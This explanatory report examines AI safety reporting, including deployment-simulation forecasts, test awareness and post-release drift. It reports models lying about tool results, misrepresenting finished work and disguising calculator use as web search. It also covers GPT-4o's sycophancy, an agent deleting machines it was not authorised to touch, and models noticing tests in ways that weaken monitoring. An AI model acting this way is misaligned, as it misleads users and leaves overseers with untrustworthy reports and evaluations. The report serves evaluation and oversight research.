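OpenAI says that safety scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and test sets change. It advises against following one score through several years of cards, and each table is meant to be read on its own.

OpenAI re-runs older models using their latest versions, as it does for its hallucination figures, so a model's score can change from one system card to the next even when the test is the same. This makes the comparison with the new model fairer, but it can hide how the older model has changed since its release.

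Readers could easily misread the scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" because the label covers two versions of the model. Its gore score rose from 0.708 in July to 0.765 in August. In between, OpenAI released a new version, and it ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings that it deploys. The rise may reflect a better model, a different setting or a change in the test. It doesn't show whether Codex became safer, because Codex continued to use the July version.

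OpenAI also changes the categories. In the GPT-5.6 card, it merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". It explained both changes and said the second affected only the name. Without that note, a reader could easily have thought OpenAI had stopped testing for violence. By September the main measure had changed from "not_unsafe", which checked the model's output, to a "safe completion rate", which also covers its actions. The extension is sensible for agents, but it makes a small change in the score hard to interpret.

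Vendors drop other tests because nearly every model passes them. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart. One test, which used attacks hidden in data from connected services, was clearly saturated, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.000. But on the other, which covered search and function calls, OpenAI had reported only 0.910 for Sol two months earlier. Astra may have reached the maximum, but OpenAI could have shown this by reporting the old test once more alongside its replacement.

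OpenAI has kept a longer series for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Because longer answers can earn more points, OpenAI adjusts each score for length:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - 2.99 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

$S$ is the original score out of 100 and $L$ is the average answer length in characters. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so it loses 13.3 points.

| Model | Original score | Adjusted for length |
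|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the best original score and the worst adjusted one, so a change in the scoring rule can turn an improvement into a regression. The adjusted scores rose with each of the last three releases, but only Astra scored higher than GPT-5, which a reader would miss by comparing each model only with the one before it. OpenAI considers HealthBench close to the point where noise hides further progress and recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians. GPT-5 scored 46.2 on that version and Astra scored 64.7. OpenAI still publishes results for both tests, so readers can judge the effect of the change.

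### Corrections

The Astra scores in that table are corrected. On September 22, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI replaced its HealthBench results for Astra because it had misconfigured the original tests. It recorded the correction and the reason in a dated change log at the top of the card, and repeated the notice in the section with the results. Astra's corrected scores were 4.2 points above Sol's on HealthBench Professional and 1.3 points above on HealthBench.

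OpenAI's correction would have been better still if it had kept the old figures next to the new ones. Without them, later readers of the card can't tell whether the error made Astra look better or how much it mattered. The change log also records that, to reduce confusion, OpenAI removed a chart comparing models on a measure of test awareness, but it doesn't include what the chart showed.

OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests the same day and published Astra's results on both the old and new versions, so readers can relate the old results to the new ones.

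### The charge of selective reporting

Critics say developers choose what to disclose. *GPT-5.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls OpenAI's system card a light read by the blogger's standards and says it lacks much of what Anthropic includes in its own. Since developers choose the tests, baselines and wording, they can present a release favourably without publishing a false number.

Developers reply that tests have to change as models improve. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because models were scoring near the maximum on its earlier set, and a test that every model passes can reveal only severe regressions. New products also need new tests, as the voice models did. OpenAI did publish the unfavourable results discussed here, including one on self-harm that it could have left out.

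The reply justifies adding new tests, but not omitting sample sizes or dropping an old test without publishing a final result. A developer could run the old and new tests together for one release, as OpenAI did with Astra's alignment tests, and publish the number of prompts in each category. It could also keep the same layout. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has many of the same headings as the original card, so readers can at least find the matching results.

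System cards also leave out regressions so serious that the developer cancels the release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model was better at finishing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools or services without permission even when this could be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's standard. OpenAI lists no card for it among its recent ones, so the public has no failure rates to compare with those of the models OpenAI did release.

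## Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations and checking the forecast

A test on challenging prompts can show that a new model is worse than the old one, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that before release, OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation, replaying past conversations with the new model and counting how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method for general readers. The study by Williams and colleagues gives the full results, including the forecasts that were wrong.

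Developers can compare a forecast with what happens after release, which is an advantage over most safety scores. For example, a score of 0.708 on a set of difficult prompts provides no prediction to test against real conversations.

### The five steps

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
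2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. OpenAI adds any important discoveries to its list, fixes the judge's instructions for every category, and counts the flags. If the judge flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 turns.
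5. After release, OpenAI runs the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecasts.

OpenAI has to settle the judge's instructions before release, because a judge that became stricter afterwards would make an accurate forecast look too low.

Each replay covers a single reply. The conversation before it can be long, but the old model wrote the earlier replies, so a fault that builds up over several of the new model's own turns may not appear. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company still relies on other tests to look for rare and catastrophic failures.

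### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 was the stricter test. The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

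The table gives six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

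The last column also shows how often false reports occur in real use, which OpenAI's coding and search tests don't. GPT-5.4 misstated a tool's output or invented a result in about one turn in 480, three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that rise almost exactly. In about one turn in 390, GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work that it had not. The rate for fabricated facts leaves out honest mistakes, so it is not a hallucination rate.

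### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted whether each problem would become more or less common. They used the nine categories that both methods covered and all three upgrades from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

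That gap comes from a few cases. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Counting these as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes can't be used to predict an increase. Without them, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the challenging prompts in seven.

When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in nine. Neither result is much better than tossing a coin. Small changes matter less, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be small, so it can't apply the 92% figure to every forecast.

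### The assumption of no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. Williams and colleagues expected the simulation to beat this forecast, but found no evidence that it did for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.66). If the two kinds of forecast were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time.

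They scored each forecast with a standard measure of loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

$N$ is the number of real turns the judge checked, $K$ is the number it flagged, and $p$ is the forecast rate. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals the actual rate, $K/N$. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher.

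Errors in common categories dominate that average. The simulation did worst against the assumption of no change on fabricated facts, where it forecast that the rate would halve and the rate rose instead. Without that category, the simulation would have had the lower average. OpenAI acknowledges that its judge is less precise for fabricated facts than for other categories, so the result partly depends on one of the weaker measurements.

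The comparison for fabricated facts initially contained a transcription error. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. With the wrong figure, p was 0.20. The team found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, corrected it and published both results, although the correction weakened the case for its own method.

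Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. The median error is also about the same for both, at a factor of 1.5.

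The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Singling out large changes favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly there. But assuming no change can never predict the large changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

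The simulation forecast actual rates better than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). To turn scores on challenging prompts into rates, the team fitted a line for each category to results from only three earlier models. The team doesn't treat the result as confirmed, because it corrected an error in the challenging-prompt baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release beat neither baseline by a significant margin.

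### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

Calculator hacking is a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web, so a user may think the answer comes from a source. In retrospect, the automated audit would have found this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. That result is encouraging, but it is a single case, because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

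The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but its rate then tripled.

Williams and colleagues traced their errors to two sources by running another simulation after the release. Let $r(\text{5.4})$ be GPT-5.4's actual rate, and let $r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})$ be its rate when it writes the next reply in conversations from GPT-5.2's period. Then:

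$$\frac{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})}{r(\text{5.4})} = \frac{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})}{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.4})} \times \frac{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.4})}{r(\text{5.4})}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the actual rate. The first factor on the right is the error from the mix of conversations, because its two rates differ only in where the conversations came from. The second is the environment error, because its two rates cover the same model and period and differ only in whether the environment is simulated or live. Suppose the actual rate is 40 per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 20, and a replay of the old model's conversations gives 30. The simulated environment halves the rate and the older mix of conversations raises it by half, so the two errors partly cancel and the forecast of 30 is only 25% too low.

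The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that the software for sampling replies differed from the software ChatGPT uses, and says it has since fixed this.

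That is better for OpenAI than the reverse would have been, because a developer can improve its simulation but can't know what users will ask next month. Using the most recent conversations may reduce the error from changes in what users ask, although misbehaviour rates also vary considerably while a single model is in service.

In July, OpenAI reported no calculator hacking in its replays of GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the simulation had missed about 95% of this behaviour. The simulation had improved by July, but until OpenAI publishes a rate from real conversations, the count of zero is weak evidence that the model doesn't do this.

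### Whether the model can tell a replay from real use

Replays also reduce test awareness, which Williams and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations, in replays, and in traditional tests of alignment and ability.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call labels the transcript as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
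| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file. Replays avoid this because a real user wrote the prompt. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classified as evaluations came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

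These results are the strongest support for deployment simulation, but they cover only chat, where the new model writes a single reply and usually has few tools.

### Replaying the work of an agent

The main study excluded API, Enterprise and Codex traffic, so its accuracy figures are very weak evidence about business agents, including the parcel company's, and no evidence about the coding agents OpenAI sells.

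Agent sessions are also harder to replay. A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be realistic, but the model could cause the harms the test is meant to warn about, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

OpenAI's answer is a tool simulator, a second language model that makes up the result each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested one on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, drawn from those for which the company had kept a full copy of the code. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

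- the record of the original task, so that it could repeat the same results, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 judged realism by comparing a real ending with a simulated ending to the same task and picking the one it thought was real. It picked simulated endings made without the extra help 11.6% of the time and those made with all of it 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a further check, replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself gave rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones.

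The parcel company could use the same approach before switching models. It has the old conversations, and a simulator could return the logged tracking records and refund errors without moving any money. The company has enough conversations to forecast common failures but not rare ones, a limit that also applies to its own monitoring.

### The forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. It compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, so that any error affecting both simulations equally would cancel out. This comparison helps only if the two models react to the artificial environment in the same way.

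OpenAI expected disallowed content to stay about the same on average. The two significant changes it reported were the rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. For dishonesty, it forecast the 30% reduction in misrepresented work and a reduction of about 10% in concealed uncertainty.

OpenAI's uncorrected tests at the 0.1 level can report a change in up to one in ten of the categories that haven't changed. If OpenAI tested about 20 categories, as Williams and colleagues did, and none had changed, it could expect up to two false findings. One in ten is therefore a share of the unchanged categories, not of the findings. OpenAI reported four significant changes, and as many as two of them could easily be chance. (The Fisher test it used is cautious with rare events, so the true number is probably lower.)

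A simple correction would divide 0.1 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.005 for 20 categories. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays in the text. If it replayed 100,000 conversations with each model, the judge flagged about 50 GPT-5.5 replies and 70 Sol replies for sexual content, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. That is below OpenAI's threshold of 0.1 but far above the corrected one.

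The lenient threshold is reasonable when screening for danger, since a developer may prefer a false alarm to a missed problem. It therefore suits a warning about sexual content better than a claim that the model misrepresents its work less often.

OpenAI also replayed its staff's coding tasks and found that Sol took severity-3 actions, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. In one example from internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost.

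The forecasts for the next generation were more favourable. OpenAI gives these counts of flags at severity 3 or above, from replays of the same tasks with both models:

| Models compared | Tasks | Older model's flags | Newer model's flags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) | 53% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 66 (0.131%) | 42 (0.083%) | 36% fewer |

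If each model and its predecessor were equally likely to draw a flag, chance would produce a gap as large as Astra's less than once in a thousand comparisons, and a gap as large as GPT-6 Sol's about once in 50. Neither model improved on everything. Astra drew more flags than its predecessor for searching for credentials, and GPT-6 Sol drew more than its predecessor for moving data where it shouldn't go.

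Astra's shorter and less revealing chain of thought could explain part of its improvement, because the monitor relies on that reasoning. For this to explain all of the improvement, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch a severe action by Astra as one by GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning.

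Test awareness is harder to dismiss. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. On this measure, the replays of Astra's coding tasks did not match real use as closely as the ChatGPT replays did. Some of the gap may come from differences between models, because several models produced the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, though this would not remove tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

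GPT-5.6 Sol is also a weak baseline for judging Astra's improvement, because behaviour had already worsened twice. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of internal coding, and Sol then took more severe actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since changed its severity levels and its list of categories, so the published results don't show whether Astra behaves better than GPT-5.4 did.

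### The missing check

Comparing a forecast with the model's behaviour after release distinguishes it from an ordinary test score, but OpenAI has not kept up this comparison in its main system cards. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said that changes to its pipeline had made it "infeasible to fairly validate" its published GPT-5.5 forecasts. It promised to make such checks a priority in future cards.

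The chapters on model safety and alignment in the Astra card don't compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with what happened in ChatGPT, and they give no new forecast for ChatGPT. Readers still can't tell from these chapters whether sexual content rose to 0.07% or whether misrepresented work fell by 30%.

Lack of time is not an obvious explanation. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used conversations from the second and third weeks after release, and eight weeks passed between the GPT-5.6 card and the Astra card.

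OpenAI has a reasonable argument for changing the pipeline, since the old one produced errors as large as the one for calculator hacking. But it could still check the old forecasts by storing the judges and data filters it used for each one and running them once on the new model's conversations, even if it had already adopted better ones for the next release. It could publish the result without waiting for a major launch, because it issues addenda between launches, including October updates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

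The GPT-5.6 card contains two partial checks. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. This tests the environment, but not the forecast for a new model with new conversations. OpenAI also said that its monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase in severe actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. That is closer to a proper check, but OpenAI gave no figures for it in the text.

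### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well about 100,000 of these conversations predict the behaviour of recent OpenAI models. Both work for OpenAI and could compare the results with its private data, so the study is not an independent test of what outsiders could do.

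WildChat gave usable but rough forecasts. In the main study's comparison, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Some were much further off than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's results, 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an outsider who forecast 10 cases per 100,000 would have to allow for anything from about one to 110.

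Outsiders also can't see a model's full chain of thought, which the judge uses to detect dishonesty. Removing it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the error grew most for concealed uncertainty.

WildChat is least useful for forecasting agent misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, and found errors in them about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A researcher who wanted to forecast false refund confirmations would learn little from such conversations.

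Unlike private data, WildChat allows comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in artificial scenarios, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They got nearly the same order with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

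The agreement may also mean less than it seems to. Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings could reflect common faults, such as poorly judged refusals, more than serious misbehaviour.

Anyone with API access can replay WildChat with a Claude or Gemini model and publish a forecast. Only Anthropic or Google could check that forecast, because doing so requires their production traffic. Anthropic's scores from simulated agent sessions can't replace this check, because they are not rates. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may not predict the behaviour of other developers' models as accurately as it does for OpenAI's.

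## How agents change after release, and what companies say about it

System cards and forecasts describe a model at release. A month later, the agent that customers use may behave differently under the same name. Many operators guard against this by pinning, which means their software requests a dated version of the model, such as "gpt-4-0613", instead of a general name such as "gpt-4", which the developer can point to a newer version. Pinning works well against drift caused by that kind of switch but does little against other causes.

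### What pinning a version prevents

| Cause of drift | Example | Does pinning the model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes, where the developer offers dated versions |
| A changed system prompt or default setting | Word limits in Claude Code's prompt, April 2026 | No, but an operator that sets its own prompt and defaults avoids it |
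| A fault in the software that runs the model | Anthropic's misrouted requests, August 2025 | No |
| Changed tools or data | A tracking system renames a status field | No |
| A changed mix of users | December brings more claims for lost gifts | No |

The parcel company can pin its model and write its own prompt, but it can't control changes to the developer's servers or to its own mix of customers. If its failure rate rises, it can narrow down the cause by replaying a stored set of requests with the tool results it logged at the time. If the agent does as well on these as it used to, the cause is probably the tools, the data or the mix of users. If it does worse, the likely causes are the weights, the prompt or the serving software.

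Pinning an agent to a dated model version works only if the developer keeps serving that version under the same name. In May 2025, Google redirected the dated name of a March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version. Although Google had labelled the model a preview, customers who had deliberately requested the March version got the newer one.

Pinning also has drawbacks. The operator keeps the old version's known faults and, when the developer retires that version, has to handle the changes from several upgrades at once. People who use ChatGPT as a finished product can't pin a version, as they found in April 2025.

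### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see the model wasn't behaving as expected, and that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had therefore referred to the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a corrective prompt.

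Developers train a model partly with reward signals, which score its replies so that training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked helpful alone, but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when:

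$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

This holds once $w$ exceeds one third. Below that weight, user ratings have no effect on which reply wins, so a small increase that crosses the threshold can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Users also liked the new model in an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new version and the company compares their responses with everyone else's. This was weak evidence of improvement, because A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to win more of them should do well whether or not its answers are better. The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

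OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared in the week of the rollback. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin", but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good postmortem of an outage (Willison, 2025). In the longer account, OpenAI is unusually frank about how it made its decision. But neither account gives the number of people affected, or the rate of sycophantic replies before and after the update. In the first, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, which indicates only the possible scale.

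OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, after acknowledging that it had said too little about this update in its release notes. OpenAI had already issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year.

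### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users, even though Anthropic had not changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the model.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
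| Misconfigured servers produced stray characters and obvious code errors | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share given |

The measured extent of the first fault depends on whether you count requests or users. Only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests initially went to servers set up for very long inputs, but that share rose sharply after 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages probably went there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than either percentage suggests.

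The rate of misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, another seller of access to Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two operators using the same pinned model could have received noticeably different service because they bought it from different companies.

The compiler bug was harder to find. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. On one type of chip, parts of this calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could produce different results for which token was most probable. The software then sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had patched one form of the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed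 the patch, believing the rewrite had fixed the root cause. Removing the patch exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

An error like this can make an agent report work it hasn't done, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Suppose the parcel agent's refund tool fails, and the model gives "failed" a probability of 70%, "pending" 20% and "complete" 10%. The agent would normally tell one customer in ten that the refund was complete. If the software drops "failed" from the options, the agent would tell one customer in three that it was complete.

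The bug's effects also depended on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A customer who tried to reproduce a bad answer could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong. Anthropic fixed the bug by switching to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. This changed the model's output a little, and Anthropic advised that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

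Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and published its account on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and the symptoms varied across platforms in a way that did not suggest a single cause.

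Faults of this kind are hard to detect from average failure rates when they affect few requests. Suppose requests sent to the wrong servers failed 10% of the time instead of 5%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would rise only to 5.04%, and detecting that rise would take about 4.7 million requests from each period. If 16% were affected, the rate would rise to 5.8%, and about 12,500 requests from each period would be enough. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 430 requests from each, but the company would have to record which server handled each request and think to compare them.

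Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on its production systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. It also denied ever lowering a model's quality because of demand or server load.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Six months later, Anthropic received a second round of complaints, this time about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributes them to three changes in the product around the model.

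| Change | Live | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | Coding quality fell |

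Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its own tests showed that medium effort made the agent slightly less intelligent but much faster. It explained the change within the product and later added notices to help people switch back, but most users kept the default. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models can therefore be true of the weights even when a deliberate change has made the agent most customers use worse.

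The second change disrupted long tasks the most. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session, but a bug made the software keep discarding all but the latest block for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

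The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A test suite that starts each task in a new session would never trigger a fault like this.

The third change was a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested the prompt for weeks and seen no regression. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

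InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw varied widely depending on the date and the features they used. Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its findings on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. It did not disclose what share of users or sessions any of the changes affected. For the second change, it could have reported how many sessions had been idle for more than an hour, which would have given readers an upper limit on the number affected.

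Anthropic said that the API was unaffected, but the changes reached its Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents. A vendor that had pinned its Claude model could therefore still have seen its product change. To guard against this, a vendor would need to pin the SDK version too, and test each new SDK release before customers get it.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same build as customers. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers on the day it published the account.

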